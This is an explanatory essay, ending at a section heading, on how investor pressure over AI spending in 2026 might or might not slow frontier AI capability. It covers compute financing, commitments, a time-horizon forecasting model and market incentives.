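# Why investor cost discipline may not slow frontier AI capability

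## How investors' money becomes AI capability

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Training these models takes so much computing that the developers and their suppliers raise a large part of the money from investors, and in the autumn of 2026 many investors began to object to the cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure that year, and links fears about that spending to the fall in share prices.

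Cost discipline is investor pressure on a company to spend less or to show a return on its spending. It could plausibly slow AI progress, as some people who want slower progress hope, since less money buys fewer chips, which should mean weaker models. But the effect depends on which spending is cut. Investors' money passes through several companies before it pays for a model, and each company has some freedom over what to cut.

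### From the investor to the data centre

An investor can put money into a hyperscaler, a company that runs data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta. Until recently, these companies paid for their data centres with money from their profitable older businesses. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Free cash flow is the cash left from operations after capex. When it turns negative, a company must draw on reserves, borrow or sell shares.

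In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reported that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter. That was more than double the figure a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than the cash from their operations. Only Microsoft generated enough cash from its operations to cover its spending. Amazon's free cash flow for the third quarter was minus $33.5 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times.

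The dollar could instead go to a neocloud, a younger company that rents out AI chips and usually buys them with debt. CoreWeave owed about $47 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), a report on a German investor site. A neocloud has no advertising or retail business to help fund its growth, so that growth depends heavily on what lenders will accept.

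An investor can also back a developer directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, plus $26 billion from a group of chip and cloud companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Most of the money invested in either company therefore goes to hyperscalers and neoclouds as rent, which they count on when they borrow to build more.

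Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing. Because some of the money they invest comes back to them as revenue, they have a reason to keep funding Anthropic that ordinary shareholders lack.

Money also takes time to become computing capacity. Anthropic's prospectus describes capacity that the company bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If that lag holds, investor pressure in November 2026 mainly affects computing that arrives from late 2027. Much of the computing due before then is already under contract. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.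 It can leave most of the large contracts only if the supplier defaults or fails to deliver. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

Much capex is not spent on frontier models. Epoch AI's median estimates of the five leading developers' computing capacity add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). By then Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Google and Amazon also supply chips they designed themselves. Many of the other chips run cloud services, advertising systems and other companies' AI products. A hyperscaler could therefore cut capex without reducing the number of chips its own frontier researchers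 have, though it could instead protect its advertising business and give the researchers fewer.

### From the data centre to the model

Inference means running a finished model for users. Researchers use experiments to learn what is worth doing at full size. These include trial runs at various scales and work such as generating artificial training data. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Research compute covers experiments and training runs, but not inference.

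Anthropic's prospectus gives the most recent published split, though Tom's Hardware had to estimate part of it. The research line includes the company's own use of Claude.

| Anthropic's computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
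| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Other developers divide their computing differently. Epoch AI estimates that research and inference used roughly equal shares of OpenAI's computing in 2025, after research used more in 2024. Anthropic treats its computing as one pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. A developer with such a pool can respond to investors by moving chips from research to paying customers, without cancelling any orders.

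Final training runs account for a small part of AI developers' spending on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research compute spending went to the final runs of released models, using the number of operations each run needed and the rental price of chips. The estimated share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The error bars are wide, and one video model accounts for much of MiniMax's higher figure.

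If OpenAI's old ratio held at Anthropic today, which nobody outside the company can check, six or seven cents of each dollar spent on computing would go to final training runs and around 60 cents to experiments and internal use. A developer short of money could therefore probably still afford its next big run by cutting back on experiments, but the model after that would have a worse training recipe.

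How much researchers get from their computing also depends on their methods. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less computing to reach a given capability. Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so twice the chips with methods three times as efficient gives six times the effective compute. Capability is what the resulting model can do. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

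### How investors press

When investors sell a company's shares, the price falls, but the company loses no cash. The lower price hurts the company when it wants to sell new shares. Subhani (2026) reports in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* that Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its results in late October 2026. After a fall of that size, a company must issue about 15% more shares to raise the same sum. A company with other sources of money can keep spending despite the fall. Meta's shares dropped as much as 14% in one day in October 2025, when it warned of much higher spending, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge*. A year later, Meta was planning capex of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

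Lenders can put pressure on AI companies by charging higher interest. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 was almost 18% on 25 November 2026. That yield is a rough guide to what new lenders would charge, not the rate CoreWeave pays on bonds it has already sold. For a company that owes $47 billion, each extra percentage point of interest adds $470 million a year once it has refinanced all its debt. Lenders can also put pressure on AI developers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi gives Anthropic's bonds a rating of BB+, one notch below investment grade.

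Investors in a private developer cannot sell listed shares to put pressure on it, but they can decline the next funding round or offer worse terms. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, nearly 20% below its internal target. OpenAI has also reportedly reserved about $750 billion of computing. A company in that position needs new money or much faster growth. On the news, shares in OpenAI's computing suppliers fell in overnight trading, Oracle's by nearly 5% and CoreWeave's by about 7%.

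Shareholders can also vote, for instance to replace directors. In principle this is their most direct means of control, but founders often hold shares with special voting rights. At Anthropic, a single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote.

| | Selling shares | Charging more for debt | Declining a new round | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed hyperscaler | Yes, mainly when it needs to sell new shares | Yes, softened by cash from older businesses | Only if it sells new shares | Yes, unless founders control the votes |
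| Newly listed developer (Anthropic) | Yes, but it has just raised its money | Yes | Not until it next raises money | Blocked by the founders' share |
| Private developer (OpenAI) | No | Yes, directly and through its suppliers' costs | Yes, the main lever | Only for backers with voting rights |
| Neocloud (CoreWeave) | Yes | Yes, the main lever | Yes, when it refinances or sells shares | Depends on its share classes |

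For now, Anthropic, the newly listed developer, looks like the hardest one for investors to force to cut costs. Its shares slipped below their $83 offer price within days, but Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*, drawing on a Financial Times analysis, puts the company's funds at around $250 billion. Shareholders who sell on the exchange do not withdraw any of that money from the company.

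### What counts as a slowdown

People use the word "slowdown" for four different outcomes. Spending may grow more slowly. Companies may spend less than they did the year before. Capability may grow more slowly, with each new model improving less on the last or arriving later. Or developers may stop training more capable models altogether. Each of the first three can happen without leading to the one after it.

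The first two are easy to mix up. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, but a company could announce a cut to its plan and still spend more than last year. Microsoft trimmed its forecast this autumn, yet Finance.ua put its capex for the September quarter at $45.2 billion, compared with the $34.9 billion Bloomberg reported for the same quarter of 2025. The two sources may count leases differently.

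Suppose a company spent $100 billion on computing this year and planned to spend $160 billion next year. After investors object, it halves the increase and spends $130 billion. This could accurately be reported as a $30 billion cut to its plans, but if prices hold, the company still buys 30% more computing than it did this year. If better chips let each dollar buy 30% more computing, the increase is 69%, and if shortages raise prices by 10%, it is 18%.

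New purchases also add to the chips the company already has. Suppose it ends this year with $200 billion worth of working chips, prices stay flat and nothing wears out. It would then end next year with $330 billion worth instead of the originally planned $360 billion, reaching $330 billion a little over two months later than planned.

A two-month delay is small, but repeated cuts compound. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by about 16. If the yearly increase halved, from 150% to 75%, it would grow only about 5-fold over the same period. Lasting investor pressure would therefore matter far more than one bad quarter, even if spending never fell.

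Capability progress can also slow while spending rises, for example if developers hold back for safety reasons. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, the asset manager Invesco treated the idea as a threat to demand for computing and therefore to the investment boom.

### The links that must hold

For investor pressure to slow frontier capability, each of these has to be true at least in part:

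1. The pressure reaches a company that matters to the frontier, and that company cannot wait it out on its reserves or find another backer.
2. The company responds by buying or renting less computing than it otherwise would have, instead of saving on something else.
3. The loss falls on research compute. Developers can also rent what others have to spare: SpaceX already lets capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that Meta could sell any surplus.
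4. Better methods do not make up the difference. A developer that loses 20% of its research compute while its methods become 50% more efficient still has 20% more effective compute than before. That is less growth than it would have had with all its chips, unless scarcity itself pushes researchers to find savings faster.
5. The leading developers feel it together. If one runs short and a rival takes over its chips and staff, the best available model may improve almost as fast as before. The result would be consolidation, a fall in the number of independent developers through failure, merger or purchase. Customers might also turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

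Slower capability growth lowers risk only if somebody uses the extra time, for instance to test models or write rules, and a developer short of money may cut its safety work before its products. Progress could also speed up again later. If companies finish the data centres they have already started while developers cannot afford to fill them with training runs, a compute overhang (computing capacity not yet used for training) could build up, and capability could jump when somebody uses it.

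## The case that tighter funding slows AI progress

Tighter funding could slow AI progress even if spending keeps growing. If models have improved because developers used far more computing each year, smaller yearly increases should bring smaller improvements. A commenter on a 2024 post by the writer Benjamin Todd about a possible crash in AI shares argued that this dependence makes AI unusually sensitive to funding. The commenter pointed out that Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so tighter funding would hardly have held back the iPhone. AI progress, in contrast, relies on computing and a workforce that have both grown exponentially along with investment.

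*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Becker works at METR, the research group that introduced the time horizon as a measure of AI capability. The paper's main result is that halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

### From computing to time horizons

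The model starts from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, AI agents' time horizon on software tasks, measured at a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's research compute also grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025, according to a series that Whitfill and colleagues compiled from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. The two grew at nearly the same rate.

Two things can grow together without one causing the other, so the model also needs a reason why more computing would lengthen the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on effective compute:

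Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing used to train the model, and A is the multiplier for better methods. F can be any smooth function.

They also assume that better methods come from experiments, which need computing of their own:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the computing power used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much research speeds up with more experiments, and β sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve. Economists have used equations of this form since the 1990s to describe research in general.

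If E stayed constant, the growth rate of A would fall towards zero, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If E keeps growing, the extra experiments offset the extra difficulty. The growth of A then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of E:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The remaining step combines the two routes by which computing lengthens the horizon. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, then:

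growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Until 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that requires ε to have been constant too. F is then a power law, which means that a given percentage increase in effective compute always produces the same percentage increase in the horizon, whatever the starting level. If ε stays constant from now on, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

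Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, based on earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, each doubling of research compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.85, and nearly half of that effect comes through better methods. In this model, developers need chips to find more efficient training methods as well as to train, so tighter funding slows both the training runs and the search for methods that could make up for a shortage of chips.

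### A test on two model families

Checking whether ε is constant requires models that differ in computing but not in methods. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two open-weight families that each come in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from scores on standard benchmarks.

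This gave 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to all 30, but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that the different starting levels left unexplained (R² = 0.906).

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the larger models with less data relative to their size. The ratio of data to size has probably stayed closer to constant among the models behind METR's trend. To correct for the difference, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss (average prediction error) with the best balance of size and data. This raised R² to 0.949. The resulting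 slope implies that, with unchanged methods, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The fit is good, but it comes from only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. It also tests only the effect of training compute, because methods barely change within a family. Nearly half of the predicted slowdown depends on whether more computing for experiments leads to better methods, and the evidence for that link is indirect. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how fast methods must have improved to explain the growth in horizons. Their estimate of about 3.5-fold a year is close to an earlier one, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

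### A slowdown in OpenAI's own plans

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its spending on computing up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, OpenAI's computing grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate and that the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing as it did from 2018 to 2025.

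On these assumptions, a model with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if computing had kept growing at its old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the growth needed to reach one month happens after computing growth has slowed. For the same reason, the projected delays are longer for distant milestones than for near ones.

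The gap between the two reliability levels matters because a system that fails half the time has limited use. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. If the model is right, a funding squeeze would delay dependable AI more than AI that works half the time.

These delays appear even though OpenAI's spending rises throughout the plan, and investor pressure would add to them. But the dates are no longer current as a forecast, because OpenAI's plans have changed. The headline of The Information's article put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion, and by late November 2026 the company had reportedly reserved about $750 billion of computing. The two sums may cover different years, so they can't be used to update the model's growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

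They also checked what happens if the flattening among large models is real, so that ε falls as computing grows. This version fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and predicts a longer delay. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two. With diminishing returns, a developer needs much more computing to reach each milestone and has to accumulate more of it during the years of slow growth. If returns rise instead, the delays would be shorter than in the main projection.

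### A worked example

Suppose that horizons double every four months, which is close to recent estimates, and that investor pressure then halves the compound growth rate of research compute. A developer that used to quadruple its compute every year would now double it. Under the model, horizons would then double every eight months. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a working month, requires 3.4 doublings, so it would take about 27 months instead of 13.5.

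The example is illustrative, since METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Some other flaws in the measure matter less here. For example, METR says that averaging its human completion times differently would raise them by about 25%. That would lengthen every horizon by roughly the same proportion, so the doubling time would hardly change.

A more serious problem is that a four-month doubling time is hard to reconcile with the model's own numbers. At that rate, horizons grow eightfold a year, which would require research compute to grow more than tenfold a year with the values of ε and λ/β above. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the estimate in its prospectus figures. That increase would explain only about two-thirds of the growth in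 horizons, or somewhat more if a dollar also bought more compute. Either a given increase in compute now has a larger effect than Whitfill and colleagues estimated, or something else is contributing.

If something besides computing also contributes, and does not depend on funding, tighter funding would slow progress less. Halving the growth of computing would then cut the growth of horizons by a third, raising their doubling time from four months to six. Horizons would take about 20 months to grow from 16 to 167 hours.

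### Researchers as well as chips

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that computing power, not labour, limits research into better methods. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without needing more chips. They accept that the assumption is contestable and say that their model applies only until such a process begins, if it ever does. Anyone who expects AI to take over most AI research within a few years therefore has little reason to rely on the projections for the 2030s.

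In an appendix, they let progress depend on both human researchers and computing. They use an estimate that labour makes up about two-thirds of the input to OpenAI's research into methods, and assume that the company's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing then reduces the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. In the worked example, the doubling time would be 7.3 months, and reaching a horizon of one working month would take almost 25 months.

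Adding so much labour changes little for two reasons. Training compute lengthens the horizon directly, whoever designed the method, and OpenAI's staff has grown much more slowly than its computing, so continued hiring makes up for little of the loss. Hiring makes up for more of the loss if computing was growing more slowly to begin with. If research compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI reports for the computing power of AI chips sold, the same formula gives a reduction of about 40%.

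A company that cannot raise money for chips may not be able to hire either. Whitfill and colleagues think this is plausible because the same investment pays for both. If hiring slows in step with computing, the original result holds again. AI systems that do research could add labour much faster than hiring does, but they also run on chips. A developer short of computing power would therefore have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more of their experiments.

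A developer could also try to protect its models by moving computing from experiments to the final training run. The main formula leaves this out because it assumes that both grow at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the error would be small if developers already split their computing according to the returns from each use. With λ/β near 0.95, that split would be roughly even. But Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up under 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, which would leave a lot of computing that could be moved to them.

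Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 for its final run. Moving another 10 units from experiments to the final run doubles the run and cuts experiments by a ninth. In the model, this makes the horizon about 30% longer than it would otherwise be. At a four-month doubling time, that is about six weeks of progress, and the developer cannot repeat the move many times. Reallocation could mask the effect of tighter funding for one model generation but could not offset several years of slower growth.

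### Computing that is already on its way

The most common reply to this view is about timing. In *Bubble Politics*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that funding for the next few years of computing is "mostly committed" and that a crash would not stop progress towards advanced AI. He grants that the leading developers would have less access to computing and would lose some staff, but he thinks they are better protected than most AI companies. He also thinks all the computing needed for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) is arguably already on the way.

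Todd gave a similar answer to the commenter who had compared AI with the iPhone. He wrote that past investment had already "baked in" much of the growth in computing, so a cut in capex might take a couple of years to have an effect, and further advances might have attracted new investment by then. The commenter came to think it less likely that falling investment and disappointing models would reinforce each other. Neither denied the link between investment and progress, and Todd agreed that if investment in computing fell a lot and stayed down, AI capability would advance much more slowly during that time.

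The dot-com crash is a precedent for the delay. The economist Dean Baker writes in *The Magnificent Collapse of the Stock and Crypto Bubbles* that the collapse took around two years to have its full effect on the American economy. Real investment in computers fell by more than 15% from 2000 to 2001 and by another 7.5% of its 2000 level the year after. Investment in communications equipment fell mostly in the second year, by 20.5% of its 2000 level, after falling almost 12% in the first. These figures measure how quickly companies cut their equipment purchases. A funding cut would take longer to affect AI models, since developers would still have the equipment they had already bought.

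Whitfill and colleagues treat the effect of computing as immediate, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some time must pass between obtaining computing, improving methods and releasing a model. Their formula also describes how fast methods improve once that rate has settled. When computing growth slows, methods keep improving at close to the old pace for a while, because the developer is still running more experiments than it needs to sustain the new, slower rate. Whitfill and colleagues expect this adjustment to take months rather than years.

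Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so this version of the worked example assumes that investor pressure halves the growth of research compute only after that delay. The table compares it with the other versions and adds a more distant milestone, a horizon of 2,000 hours (about a working year).

| Assumption | Horizon doubles every | From 16 hours to a working month | From 16 hours to a working year |
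|---|---|---|---|
| No squeeze | 4 months | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| Computing growth halves at once | 8 months | 27 months | 56 months |
| The same, with researchers included | 7.3 months | 25 months | 51 months |
| The same, but computing explains only two-thirds of progress | 6 months | 20 months | 42 months |
| Computing growth halves after 12 months | 4 months, then 8 | 15 months | 44 months |
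| Computing growth halves after 18 months | 4 months, then 8 | 13.5 months | 38 months |

If tighter funding takes 12 to 18 months to slow computing growth, it barely changes when models' time horizons reach a working month, because they are already there or nearly there by then. They still reach a working year 10 to 16 months later than they otherwise would. So Leicht and Todd are probably right about the next year or so of progress, but their argument does little to rule out a slowdown after that.

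### Can companies get out of their commitments?

How long existing compute commitments protect AI progress from tighter funding depends on how firm they are. Someone will keep using chips that are already running as long as they earn more than they cost to power. But a reservation for 2029 is only a promise to pay, and the customer may not have the money by then.

Anthropic seems likely to meet its near-term commitments. Even before its listing, it had almost twice the cash and short-term investments it needed to cover the next 12 months' payments, and most of its large contracts are hard to leave. The main exception is the SpaceXAI deal. Investors who wanted Anthropic to spend less could push it to end that deal once the initial periods expire in early 2027.

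OpenAI's commitments are less certain. The $750 billion of computing it has reportedly reserved equals 15 years of its revenue at the late-November rate. Unless revenue grows very fast, OpenAI can pay only if investors keep supplying money, so investors have not really committed to this computing yet. If they refuse, OpenAI would have to renegotiate, and its suppliers might accept smaller or later deliveries because a customer that pays for part of its order is worth more to them than a bankrupt one. Venture investors, too, often pay in instalments and can withhold later ones if a company disappoints them.

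Suppliers can also fail to deliver. A neocloud that has promised a data centre for 2028 may still need to borrow to build it. Lenders who want a yield of almost 18% on CoreWeave's existing bonds may not lend on terms that leave the neocloud any profit. If the neocloud then defaults, its customer no longer has to pay but does not get the chips.

Todd himself has become less confident that AI spending would survive a crash. In his original post, he thought share prices could crash without much of a fall in investment, because the hyperscalers' older businesses earn steady revenue. He later told the commenter that this had seemed more plausible when hyperscalers' capex was much lower relative to their revenue and less of the spending on computing depended on debt. Results for the autumn of 2026 support his doubts, since only Microsoft, of the five big technology companies that PYMNTS examined,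 covered its capital spending from its operations. Leicht wrote *Bubble Politics* in the months after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so more than a year of the "next few years" that he considered funded has passed.

### How long would a crash delay AI?

Published estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to several years, partly because they assume different crashes. At the low end, the autumn 2025 essay *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble* predicts that a fall in share prices "would presumably slow down progress slightly". Its reasoning is that prices can fall a long way without any change in how well AI works or how much customers want it. At the time, the leading developers were struggling to get enough chips, and the price of renting even older ones was rising. The essay defines a substantial fall as a 20% drop in the Nasdaq that lasts six months, and puts the chance of one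 within the next few years at about 25%. A fall of that size would not necessarily halve the growth of any developer's computing power.

A reader commenting on the essay quoted a claim that a crisis would have "at most modest effects" on when dangerously capable AI arrives, and asked how that could be true if developers depend on raising huge sums for data centres. Another reader answered that the US or Chinese government could pay instead. That might keep progress going, but it would take a political decision that neither government had to make while private money was plentiful.

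In his 2024 post, Todd considered a larger shock. He thought a 50% fall in AI share prices could push back his forecast for transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, by "a couple of years". His figure may overstate how much a shortage of money would slow AI. *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, a forum discussion, points out that a crash can change forecasts both by leaving developers without the money to train new models and by providing evidence that AGI was further away than investors had believed. Todd mentions both lost investment and lower market expectations, but doesn't estimate their effects separately. Only the lost investment would delay AI, because evidence that AGI was always further away changes the forecast without slowing progress.

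Around the end of 2025, a commenter on the forum LessWrong expected models in 2031 to use up to 200 to 400 times as much training compute as models available at the time of the comment. The commenter thought a bursting bubble might cut that figure to as little as a third, which would still leave roughly 70- to 130-fold growth. The commenter argued that this growth needs only one developer with about $40 billion to $80 billion in annual revenue, and considered $50 billion by 2030 a conservative guess for the leading company. OpenAI had reached about that rate by November 2026, though most of its revenue already has other uses, including serving its customers.

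The delay from a threefold shortfall in computing depends on how fast computing grows afterwards. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, developers make up the difference in a little over 14 months. But the same commenter expected growth to slow sharply around 2030, when training systems would become so expensive that developers could expand them only about as fast as chips improve. If computing then grew by 40% a year, making up the same shortfall would take more than three years.

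## The case that investors want returns, not a halt

The delays that Whitfill and colleagues project depend on research compute growing more slowly, but investors may push companies to save money elsewhere. They object to AI spending because they fear it won't pay, and a company can often improve its profits without weakening its best models. The argument has three steps:

1. Investors want a return on their money.
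2. Customers pay for better models.
3. Investors therefore press companies to cut spending that earns little, and companies protect the work that improves their models.

If all three hold, cost discipline changes what AI companies spend money on more than it slows their progress. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep offering better models to justify trillion-dollar valuations. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, and Mills argues that developers can profit from that investment only by outpacing their competitors.

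### Investors who own the whole market

The claim that investors want returns rather than a halt is plausible for someone who owns shares in one developer. But index funds and large pension funds own shares in most listed companies. If one company's AI damages the others, these funds bear the loss, so they may have a financial reason to prefer caution.

Suppose a developer can add $20 billion to its own value by releasing a model without a further safety check, and $15 billion of that comes from rivals who lose customers. The release also carries a 1% chance of an incident that costs the developer $100 billion and other listed companies $3 trillion. Shareholders who own only the developer have an expected loss of $1 billion from the incident, so they expect a net gain of $19 billion. For shareholders who own the whole market, the gain is $5 billion and the expected loss is $31 billion, so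 they would want the check.

Anthropic's own warnings suggest that such losses could spread. The company told investors in its prospectus that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Uninsured losses would fall partly on other companies that the same funds own.

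This makes a fund cautious only if it thinks an incident is likely enough. In the example, releasing the model early pays even for an investor who owns everything if the chance of an incident is below about 0.16%. A fund that owns the whole market also benefits when AI makes other companies more productive, which the example leaves out. A prospectus is little help to such a fund in estimating the chance of an incident, because a company writes it for people deciding whether to buy its shares. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing only briefly covers the risks to people other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

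The argument also works better for large accidents than for extinction. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's bonds and stock perform identically if the company kills everyone. Investors can't profit from preparing for extinction, so share prices are weak evidence of how likely it is.

Even a fund that wants caution has limited ways to get it. One is a shareholder proposal, which shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. In the United States, most of these proposals are advisory and ask for something like a report or better board oversight. Winning a majority would not normally oblige a company to delay a model, and founders with special voting shares can often defeat the proposal anyway.

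### Do better models earn more?

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That seems to support the second step. But many customers switch to the newest model when it comes out, and some of them would have kept paying for the old one.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is better evidence. Its revenue grew 45% over the previous quarter, down from 145% growth in the second. thezvi links the slowdown to a period when users disliked several new Claude models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people, though data-retention rules and a seasonal dip may also have contributed. If thezvi is right, customers do notice when a developer's models fall behind. Still, Anthropic was hardly losing its customers, since growth of 45% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year.

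Spending on Vercel, a platform for software developers, also suggests that customers will pay more for better models. Open-weight models processed more than half of the platform's text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent there. Customers seem to use cheap models for much of their traffic and pay for Claude for harder or more valuable work.

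The premium may not last if rivals can copy each advance quickly. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. The Chinese developer Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. If a new model earns extra money for only a few months, investors might reasonably ask why a company should pay to develop it.

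But fast copying also makes it more costly to skip a new model. Suppose a model costs $3 billion and earns an extra $1 billion a month until rivals match it. It makes $1 billion with a four-month lead but loses $1 billion with a two-month lead. If the developer skips the model and its rivals don't, it might lose $1 billion a month in existing business until it catches up. If catching up takes more than a month, skipping the model costs more than training it for a two-month lead.

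A developer in this position may keep spending on capability even though investors would earn more if the whole industry slowed down. In the example, a joint delay would save every developer money without any of them losing customers. So investors have more reason to oppose a slowdown by one company than one that includes its competitors. Anthropic takes a similar position in its prospectus. According to thezvi, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

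### Would companies protect research?

Investors who want returns might prefer that a company serve more customers with the models it already has. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, estimated from its second-quarter revenue and growth rate, while it spent at most $2.38 billion on computing for customers. Each dollar of that computing brought in almost $7 of revenue. Training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion and brought in little revenue directly.

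If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its research computing to customers and earned the same rate, it would have gained about $4 billion in revenue in six months. It probably would have earned less, since the customers it was not already serving may have been willing to pay less. But when customers want more computing than a developer can supply, using a chip for research costs the developer sales as well as rent.

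Several analysts think existing models could support AI companies through a pause. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis did not expect a pause to slow growth materially, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Invesco argued that existing models are useful enough for adoption to keep growing, especially as developers find cheaper ways to offer the same capability.

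This objection is strongest over a few quarters. Over a year or more, rivals would release better models, and a developer that had stopped training would have to cut prices or lose customers. Anthropic has so far given research a growing share of its computing, so its managers evidently expect research to be profitable. But its founders control the vote, so this allocation doesn't show what outside shareholders would have chosen.

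### The market's reaction in September 2026

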